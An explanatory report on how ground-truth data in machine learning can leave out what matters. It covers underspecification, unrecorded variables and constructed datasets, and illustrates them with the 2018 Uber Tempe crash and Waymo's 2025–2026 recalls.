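# Ground truth in machine learning and what happens when it leaves something out

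## What ground truth means and how a model learns from it

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of recorded answers that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. It might be a radiologist's note on each X-ray image for a program that looks for tumours, or a label marking each message as spam or not spam for an email filter. Training finds a rule that reproduces these answers, and developers then judge the rule by how well it reproduces other answers they held back. This is called supervised learning.

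Ground-truth answers come from people and instruments. Someone decides which cases to collect, what to record about each one, which answers to allow and what to do when two people disagree, and these decisions leave things out. The omissions are usually harmless. But sometimes the right answer depends on what was left out, and then a model can do well on every test its developers give it and still fail once people rely on it.

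### From aerial photographs to training data

The phrase "ground truth" is older than computing. *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term* (Woodhouse, 2021) traces it through dictionaries, journal databases and intelligence archives. In a poem of 1833 it meant a fundamental truth, possibly after the German *Grundwahrheit*. The modern sense seems to come from military reconnaissance. Three documents in the CIA's archive, all from the first weeks of 1964, use it for the actual conditions beneath an aircraft's sensors. The ground truth requested in one of them included hourly weather reports for the 24 hours before the flight, flash photographs of the target, airport logs, and an analysis of all the exposed materials in the target area. By 1965 the term had reached civilian remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites.

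*The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing* (Hoffer, 1971), a talk that NASA issued as a report in 1972, describes what ground truth meant in practice. Hoffer's laboratory at Purdue University flew cameras and scanners over the university's agronomy farm and tried to identify the crops from the light they reflected. Fields of the same crop often looked different from the air, so the researchers checked on the ground to find out why. They could see or measure some of the causes, such as the width of the rows or an insect infestation. They had to ask the farmer or the agronomist in charge about others, such as the variety of seed, the date of planting or the fertiliser used. If they checked the condition of a crop even a day or two after the flight, they could seriously misread the image, and in studies of water temperature a gap of even two hours was critical.

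Hoffer reported that the term had already "fallen into disfavor". Collection errors sometimes made the ground truth false, and so many variables were involved that one could wonder what the truth was. He preferred "surface observations". Half a century later, Woodhouse makes a longer case for dropping the term. He argues that scientists have an accepted reference value, which is a measurement they trust more than the one they are testing. Every measurement, including the trusted one, is an approximation.

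Ground truth came into machine learning with satellite images. In *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information for a Supervised Approach*, written for NASA, Joyce (1978) explained how to collect ground truth so that a computer could classify land cover in Landsat images. Staff chose sample sites where they knew what covered the ground, and the computer used the readings from those sites to classify the rest of the scene, as in supervised learning today. Tollmann (2024) recounts in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture* that the guide recommended trying to find at least three training sites for each type of cover. It also warned that a site may look uniform to a person when the scanner's readings vary across it.

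The meaning has since widened, and one of the Oxford English Dictionary's definitions now covers any set of data that people consider accurate and use to calibrate a model or an algorithm. Woodhouse counted 27,348 articles outside remote sensing that use the phrase, 22,302 of them in computer science and engineering. In much of that work there is no physical site to visit, and nobody checks the results against anything beyond the recorded data.

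### A small example

Suppose a developer wants a model that tells from an aerial image whether a field holds corn or soybeans. She visits eight fields and writes down what grows in each. Every field is an example. The properties she takes from the image are the input variables, here the field's brightness in infrared light and the distance between its rows. The crop is the label. The examples together with their labels make up the reference data. (The figures are invented.)

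| Field | Infrared brightness | Row spacing (cm) | Label | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 95 | corn | training |
| 2 | 41 | 100 | corn | training |
| 3 | 36 | 90 | corn | training |
| 4 | 52 | 45 | soybeans | training |
| 5 | 55 | 50 | soybeans | training |
| 6 | 50 | 40 | soybeans | training |
| 7 | 39 | 95 | corn | held out |
| 8 | 53 | 45 | soybeans | held out |

Fields 7 and 8 are the held-out test set, which the developer uses only after training, to measure accuracy. Larger projects usually divide the data into a training set, a validation set for checking the model during development, and a test set for the final estimate of accuracy, as Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025).

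Training itself is a search. The developer fixes a family F of possible rules, for instance all neural networks of a certain shape. She also chooses a loss, written ℓ(f(x), y), which measures how far the model's answer f(x) is from the label y. In the simplest version the loss is 0 when the two match and 1 when they do not. Given n training examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the task is then:

choose f in F to minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

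That is the average loss over the recorded examples. For a neural network, the computer starts from arbitrary numerical settings and adjusts them in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average. Only the recorded pairs count toward the average, so it isn't affected by a crop the developer never came across or a fact about a field that she did not write down.

The usual reason for expecting the resulting rule to work on fields she never visited is an assumption that new fields come from the same source, P, as the recorded ones and in the same proportions. If the held-out examples are a random draw from P, a low loss on them is good evidence of a low average loss on further cases from P, but it is no evidence about cases from anywhere else. A difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on is called a distribution shift.

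### Models that a test does not separate

Two different rules fit the table perfectly. The brightness rule labels a field "corn" if its infrared brightness is below 45. The spacing rule labels a field "corn" if its rows are more than 70 cm apart. Each rule gets all six training fields and both held-out fields right.

Now a farmer sows soybeans in rows 90 cm apart, and the field has a brightness of 52. The brightness rule classifies the field as soybeans, and the spacing rule classifies it as corn. A developer who looks only at the scores has no reason to prefer either rule. Testing on a thousand more fields from the same district would not help her choose, as long as the farmers there plant corn in wide rows and soybeans in narrow ones.

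This condition is called underspecification, and the standard treatment of it is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. The model it returns then depends on seemingly unimportant choices, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

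The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a common model of an epidemic, with no neural network. In this model, β is the rate at which infectious people pass on the disease and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. At the beginning almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.15 with D = 20 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.10 a day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infectious in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. Their paper shows a pair of fits whose peaks are orders of magnitude apart. More precise counts from the same early weeks would hardly help to separate β from D. Epidemiologists do that with other information, such as studies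 of how long patients stay infectious.

The same paper also looks for the effect in neural networks. It compares 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed. On ordinary held-out photographs they averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so they were interchangeable by the usual test. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The drop in the average is ordinary distribution shift, but the wider spread points to underspecification, because all 50 copies had learned from the same data. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was also a poor guide to its score on the pixelated ones.

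A medical model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina behaved similarly. The researchers made ten copies of it that differed only in the random start of the last stage of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera. On a fifth type, the copies' accuracy varied more than it did on the standard test set. Two copies gave probability estimates that were about equally reliable on each of the four familiar cameras but differed in reliability on the new one. The fifth camera's sample was small (287 images), but the greater variation in accuracy was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007 in a one-sided test).

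All these models are small by today's standards, and newer ones may show more or less of this spread. A larger model in the same study also showed it. Its copies averaged 86.2% on ordinary photographs and 55.5% on pixelated ones, with standard deviations of about 0.1 and 0.8 points. The argument about the test set does not depend on model size. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which use data that developers have deliberately made different from the training data. But developers still have to think of which differences to test, and one who has never seen soybeans in wide rows may not think to include them.

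### A variable that nobody wrote down

In the crop table, a good rule was available, but training might not find it. The problem is worse when the answer depends on something missing from the input variables, because the best possible rule for the recorded cases may then be a bad rule elsewhere.

Let x stand for the recorded input variables, y for the label, and z for an unrecorded variable, meaning a property that affects the answer but was never written down. By the rules of probability,

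p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) p(z|x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of the label y among cases with the inputs x, and the sum runs over all the values z can take. A model given only x can at best learn the left-hand side, which is an average over the values of z, weighted by how common each value was among the recorded examples with those inputs.

Planting date makes a plausible z, since it is one of the facts that Hoffer's group could learn only by asking. Suppose that a certain reading x means corn in 90% of early-planted fields but in only 20% of late-planted ones. Suppose also that, where the developer collected her data, 80% of the fields with this reading were early-planted. Then

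p(corn|x) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

and the model answers "corn", which is right about three times in four. The following spring is wet and most farmers plant late, so that only 20% of the fields with this reading are early-planted. Now

p(corn|x) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34

The model still predicts corn from the same reading, but it is now right only about one time in three. The link between reading and crop hasn't changed in either early-planted or late-planted fields; only p(z|x) has. If the developer had recorded the planting date, the model could have predicted corn for early fields and soybeans for late ones, and been right 88% of the time in the first year and 82% in the second.

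The formula also shows that a missing variable is harmless in two cases. If p(y|x,z) is the same for every value of z, the mix makes no difference. If the mix does not change, the learned average stays correct. Most of what people leave out of a data set is harmless for one of these reasons, which is why supervised learning works as often as it does.

D'Amour and colleagues cite a medical case with this structure, in which a classifier for skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they believed to be cancerous. The surgeons may have known things about the patient that the photograph did not show, so the ink was real evidence about the label, and any model with the lowest possible loss on those records had to use it. But the model is meant to help make the diagnosis, before anyone has drawn any ink.

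### How gaps get into the record

In this report, a gap is anything relevant to the task that the reference data do not contain or record. Gaps often come from reasonable decisions. The sociologist Florian Jaton watched researchers make some of these decisions during two years in a European image-processing laboratory, which he describes in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017). The researchers routinely gathered images, marked by hand what the algorithm should find, and put the images and marks together in a database that they called the ground truth. They then designed the algorithm on one part of the database and evaluated it on the rest. Jaton's *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* calls the building and use of such databases "ground-truthing". His main claim is that this work defines the problem. An algorithm solves whatever problem the database sets, which may differ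 from the one its designers first had in mind.

His example is saliency detection, the task of finding the part of a picture that first draws the eye. People disagree about which part that is, and for years the field had no ground truth for ordinary photographs. In 2007 Liu and colleagues built one. They collected 130,099 images from the internet and kept the 20,840 that, in their judgement, contained a single salient object. Three workers drew a rectangle around the object in each image, and the researchers kept the image only if the three rectangles had at least 80% of their pixels in common. That left around 13,000 images. Nine more people then labelled 5,000 of these, and most of that set became the standard for evaluation. The field could now measure progress for the first time. But the researchers had excluded pictures with several eye-catching objects, and pictures on which the workers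 disagreed, from both the training and the test images, so a high score did not show how an algorithm would handle such pictures.

Gaps come in several kinds, and one data set can have more than one of them:

- An absent situation is one that no recorded example shows, like the soybeans in wide rows, and a case of it is an out-of-distribution input, an input unlike those in the training data.
- An unrecorded variable affects the answer but is missing from the inputs, as the planting date was.
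- A proxy label is a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the one they want, a practice close to what Engelmann and Nissenbaum call "conceptual overfitting".
- Merged subgroups are sets of examples that differ in some way that matters but carry the same label, as when a farm survey puts sweet corn and animal feed under "corn".
- Discarded disagreement is what goes missing when several people, experts among them, label a case differently and the record keeps only one answer.
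- Incomplete requirements are demands on the answer that no recorded check covers, so that a model can pass every check and still produce something its users cannot use.

Even a data set that leaves nothing out can contain wrong labels, though developers tend to assume that it does not. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) reports simulations of realistic remote sensing tasks in which errors in the reference data could make a classifier's apparent accuracy very different from its real accuracy.

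### The argument that every ground truth is constructed

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that the problem goes beyond omissions because no ground truth is a neutral measurement. People make it with the help of technology, and they decide whose knowledge counts, how to interpret an observation, which values to record and who checks them. Different decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. Högberg and colleagues do not see this as a fault that researchers could remove. They want researchers to state their decisions and to claim reliability only for the setting those decisions fit, which they call "situated reliability".

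Part of the support is sociological. For *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, Högberg interviewed 15 researchers in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands who develop medical AI, and found that they weigh up sources of labels by factors such as the quality of the experts and the age of the data. The rest consists of examples, some of which have little to do with opinion. One catalogue of craters on Mars lists an impact as fresh only if there are images of the spot from before and after it. A recent crater does not qualify, whatever it looks like, if no spacecraft had photographed the place earlier. MNIST, a famous set of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels because its makers shrank them in the 1990s to suit the computers of the day. Developers have since trained thousands of classifiers that accept only that size, so anyone using one on a modern scan must shrink the scan first.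 In a popular data set on mushrooms, species of unknown edibility were prudently put in the poisonous class, but no record survives of which ones they were.

Their example of Martian terrain bears most directly on how to read a test score. A team preparing for the landing of a European rover trained a network to sort the surface, pixel by pixel, into 14 types, and it scored 74%. With the same pixels grouped into five broader classes, it scored 92%. (Högberg and colleagues call these figures accuracies. Strictly, they are averages of the area that both the model and people assigned to a class, as a share of the area that either assigned to it.) Much of the rise occurs because confusing one sort of large ripple with another is an error under 14 classes but not under five. However, the danger to a rover varies within the broad classes, and a five-class map leaves that variation out. Högberg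 and colleagues say that nobody can call either version right without knowing what the mission planners need. This seems correct, and it means that the 92% is not evidence of a better map.

In their medical example, the decision was hidden because the documentation for some public collections of MRI scans left out processing steps the scans had gone through. This processing made the models' task artificially easy. Högberg and colleagues cite 2022 work by Shimron and colleagues in which performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans, but they do not name the performance measure, so it is hard to know how bad that drop is. Testing on held-out scans from the same collection would not have exposed the problem, because those scans would have gone through the same processing.

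Every ground truth is a construction in the sense that someone chose what to record. Högberg and colleagues consider the objection that reference data are simply the best available picture of natural facts, and they answer that different choices would have produced different data. That is true, but it shows less than the title of their paper suggests, because whether corn or soybeans grow in field 4 does not depend on anybody's decision. Even Woodhouse, who wants to abolish the term "ground truth", thinks it may be a fair description in crop mapping. The developer did choose to ask about the crop, to allow two possible answers, to visit those eight fields, and not to ask when the farmer had planted. Her data set is therefore her construction even if all its labels are true. This weaker sense of construction is enough to matter for a model's reliability, because a data set made up entirely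 of true labels can have any of the gaps listed above except a proxy label.

Another objection is that more data, or more types of data, would solve the problem. Högberg and colleagues grant that this might improve performance across different settings, but reply, without arguing the point at length, that nothing can remove choice from a ground truth. The planting dates better show where the objection holds. Ten thousand more fields from the first year would only make the figure of 0.76 more precise, and the model would still fail in the wet spring. Fields from several springs would be more useful, since they would at least show the developer that the figure varies. A column for the planting date would be more useful still. So new data can close a gap if they differ from the old data in the right way, but to collect them on purpose, someone must already suspect what that difference is.

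The paper proposes building several ground truths for one task and comparing a model's results on each. It acknowledges that this requires more labelling and computing time, but weighs that against the harm of overestimating what a model can do. The comparison would have revealed the difference between 14 classes and five, but it would reveal a missing planting date only if one of the versions happened to include it.

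## Uber's 2018 test car and the pedestrian outside a crosswalk

In the crop example, the developer never thought to record the planting date, but a gap can also remain when people know about it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. Uber trained its test car operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, but it had not built that expectation into the software that predicted where people would go.

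The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added sensors, computers and its own driving system. It drove itself along routes Uber had mapped in advance, while an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

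### From detection to a predicted path

The car had eight radars, a ring of cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. When these sensors detected an object, the software tracked it and calculated its speed and heading. It then classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It assigned the object a goal typical of its class, and combined this goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to predict the paths it might take. If one of those paths crossed the car's own, the car changed its speed or direction.

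When the software classified an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it usually assigned the object the goal of driving along that lane with the traffic. It could assign a bicycle the same goal. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, which it treated as stationary and ignored unless they were directly in the car's path. Pedestrians outside a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software might still predict that such a person would cross, based on their observed speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

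That condition mattered because the software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed. It then treated the object as if the object had just appeared, and a single position doesn't show which way something is moving.

A simplified formula shows why a fixed list of goals limits prediction. (The real process took many more factors into account.) Let g be a goal. By Bayes' rule,

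p(g | class, history) ∝ p(history | g) × p(g | class)

The first factor on the right measures how well the observed positions fit the goal, and the second measures how likely the goal is for that class of object. If the designers left a goal off the list, the second factor is zero, so the product is zero too, however clearly the positions show someone walking across the road. A medical classifier that must choose from a fixed list of diseases has the same limitation.

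### The last 5.6 seconds

The radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet (107 m) ahead of the car. She was then to the left of the car's lane, about 10 feet out from the median, and walking towards the right. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's own records:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
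| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |
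| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software never predicted that Herzberg would move into the car's path. Each time it reclassified her, it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the same classification for even a tenth of a second, it could predict that she would travel along the left lane as a car or a cyclist would. At 1.5 seconds, when she was already partly in the car's lane, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking in. Three tenths of a second later, that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency.

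Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert her to do so.

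If the car could still prevent the collision after that second by braking within the limits, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the steering wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

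### Whether the car could have stopped

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from a speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was moving at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s. At the highest deceleration Uber allowed, the stopping distance was

19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 m

and the distance left was at most

19.3 × 1.2 ≈ 23 m

So even if it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, the car would have hit her at about 16 mph.

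The other limit, on how quickly deceleration could increase, made this worse. At 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained. The stopping distance rises to about 40 m, and the speed at impact to about 34 mph. If both limits had stayed in place, the car would still have hit her without the one-second delay, but about 5 mph slower than it did.

The Volvo could brake harder than Uber's limits allowed. The Tempe police calculated that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of about 21 m. If the brakes had acted instantly, the car would have stopped just short of the pedestrian or hit her at low speed.

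Even with the limits, a correct prediction slightly earlier would have let the car stop in time. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was 45 to 50 m away and needed about 42 m to stop. The software was then predicting that a bicycle would travel along the left lane.

### How far the ground truth was at fault

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, so the failure came later, in classification, prediction or both. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), an analysis of who was responsible for the crash, reports that Uber used machine-learning components to classify objects and predict their paths. The failure may therefore have come from a gap in the reference data. Uber may have had few recordings of people pushing bicycles across dark roads, which would have made such a person an out-of-distribution input. This is a guess, because the NTSB's report does not describe the training data.

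IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* gives a different explanation, that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless the person was near a crosswalk. One passage in the NTSB's report can be read that way, because it attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk and adds that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In its analysis, however, the NTSB writes that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. The rule about predicting a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed would also have been pointless if nobody away from a crosswalk could be classified as a pedestrian. The magazine's explanation is probably wrong, which leaves the misclassification unexplained.

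More labelled images might have helped if they had led the software to classify her as a pedestrian throughout, because it could then have used her movement to predict her path. But someone labelling images of a person pushing a bicycle could reasonably choose "bicyclist", and a classifier that reproduced this label perfectly would have led to the same wrong prediction, a bicycle travelling along the left lane. The software needed to predict where an object was going, and more images with the same four labels would have added information only about what kind of object it was.

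The NTSB describes the other two omissions, the missing goal and the loss of tracking history, as features of the system's design. Neither was in the labels. People had decided which goals each class could have and what should happen when a class changed. The ground truth was therefore at most part of the problem, and the clearest gap was in the designers' assumptions about how people behave.

It is harder to say how much each part contributed. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024), which uses the Tempe crash as its motivating example, points out that a wrong predicted path could come from an error inside the prediction component or from the misclassification it received. To separate the two, engineers would have to rerun the crash with one component corrected at a time.

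Uber had evidence that people cross away from crosswalks. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers while testing, though one part of the NTSB's report says "routinely" and another says "occasionally". Trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which represented jaywalkers.

Pedestrian deaths like this one are not rare. In a statement attached to the report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted that over 70% of US pedestrian deaths happened between intersections and nearly 75% in the dark. *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives similar figures for 2024, with 73% away from intersections and 76% in the dark. These are shares of deaths, so they don't show how often people cross in such places, but they do show that this case is dangerous to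 leave out.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, rather than the software, as the probable cause of the crash. It found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

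An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. Four days later, at the same time of night, a police officer in dark clothes stood at the roadside with a bicycle. A second officer, driving the same car slowly towards her, could see her from 637 feet (194 m) away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

The NTSB traced the operator's distraction partly to Uber. People are poor at watching an automated system that rarely fails, and the company had not guarded against this well enough. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It had installed cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. The NTSB listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety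 culture: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as Ryan and colleagues note, and the courts dealt only with the operator. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

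The NTSB ranked the causes as it did because it expected a test car's unfinished system to make errors. It therefore asked what Uber had done to keep those errors from hurting anyone. On this view, the missing goal was a known limitation that the company should have managed. That seems right as an account of the death, but the gap in the software is just as serious, since without the operator the car would have hit Herzberg in the same way.

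The Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the result. A standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

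### Uber's changes and the simulated rerun

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the prediction software to include crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian, and to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. The first change covers one kind of behaviour that the designers had left out. The second is more general, because it lets the software use an object's movement even when it misclassifies the object.

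Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed the car to brake hard even when this would only soften a collision, and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³. The higher limit alone would have cut the stopping distance in the Tempe situation from about 40 m to about 30 m. Uber reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but it had tested this only up to 25 mph, while the earlier tests had gone up to 45 mph. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency. Each car again carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one at the wheel looked away for several seconds.

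At the NTSB's request, Uber assessed what the changes would have done in Tempe by running the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

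The rerun is good evidence that the new software could handle this crossing, but weaker evidence about other crossings. Uber ran the test itself, on an event it had studied for months, so this was not a held-out test. The rerun also does not show which change made the difference. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, mentions that the September version contained other changes. One of them may explain why the software now recognised her as a pedestrian, since neither the new goal nor the retained history would obviously do that.

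Designers can also avoid writing a list of goals by training a model on recorded movements. Fifteen months after the crash, researchers in the same Uber group published such a method in *Predicting Motion of Vulnerable Road Users using High-Definition Maps and Efficient ConvNets* (Chou, Lin and colleagues, 2019). They trained a neural network to predict a pedestrian's or cyclist's next positions from an overhead picture of the surrounding map and traffic, along with measurements such as speed. The ground truth was where the person actually went, so nobody had to decide in advance what pedestrians may want to do.

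The method would not have removed every problem in Tempe. It relies on a separate system to detect and track people, so errors there would still affect its predictions. Training also minimises the average distance between predicted and actual positions, and a few unusual crossings barely change an average over thousands of ordinary ones. Behaviour missing from the designers' list could therefore also be too rare in the fleet's recordings for the method to learn it. Rare situations were still causing trouble for driverless taxis in 2025 and 2026.

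## Waymo's robotaxis and rare road situations, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with no driver, whereas Uber's car in Tempe was a prototype with an operator at the wheel. Waymo's driving system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013*. Even that much experience does not guarantee that a fleet has met every situation that matters, because driving has a long tail, meaning a very large number of situations that are each rare but together fairly common. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued five recalls over such situations.

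In a recall, a manufacturer formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and describes the repair. Waymo owns all its cars and can repair many defects with a software update, so a recall doesn't always require taking the cars to a garage.

| Filed | Situation | Vehicles | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | stopped school buses | 3,067 | new software |
| 6 May 2026 | flooded roads | 3,791 | limits on where and when cars drive |
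| 17 June 2026 | freeway construction zones | 3,871 | new software, advance warning of closures, more remote assistance |
| 19 November 2026 | closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | no freeway driving |
| 19 November 2026 | police directing traffic | 4,488 | new software |

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the US must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off.

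In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo notified the regulator, NHTSA, of a software fault. Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature began to cause a problem after Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users would do, in a release dated 20 August 2025. The software then sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

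Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every car so that it would no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

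Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank, and did not say whether the new prediction method was a trained model or how it had tested the method before the release. The new method may have been better on ordinary traffic and worse around school buses, which are too rare to have much effect on an average over all traffic. This is only a guess, but if it is right, there was a gap in the training or test data. The known part of the fault is a conflict between two rules of behaviour, which engineers could have created even with perfect reference data.

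The Austin school district could check the repair itself. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that all 519 of the district's buses carried cameras that recorded illegal passes. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district wrote that by 20 November it had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five of these came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that the new software was in place. Those five are weak evidence against the repair, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

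The later cases are stronger evidence. The count rose to 24 by mid-January, an increase of five in about eight weeks, or 0.6 a week. The repair may have helped, but those weeks included the winter holidays, so the rate on school days fell by less than these figures suggest.

In early December, between the update and the January count, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed. Waymo seems to have used the session to gather data as well. It told FOX 7 Austin, in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo probably suspected a gap in its data on how school buses signal, since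 it would hardly need more recordings if it already had enough. It has not published what it found.

One of the January cases also involved a human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus on the morning of 12 January and sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

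The software abstained in this incident, passing the question to a human agent, who gave the wrong label. The fault that Waymo had described in its recall does not explain the incident, because the open question was whether the bus was signalling at all. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer.

### Flooded roads and construction zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) gives the location as San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

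The software had recognised the danger but failed to stop, so more labelled images of flooded roads would not obviously have helped. Waymo again left the space for the cause blank, and the failure could have come from the training data or from a rule that an engineer wrote. On the same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads were at high risk of flooding. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

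NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones on three days. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs that the software did not recognise. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into the construction area.

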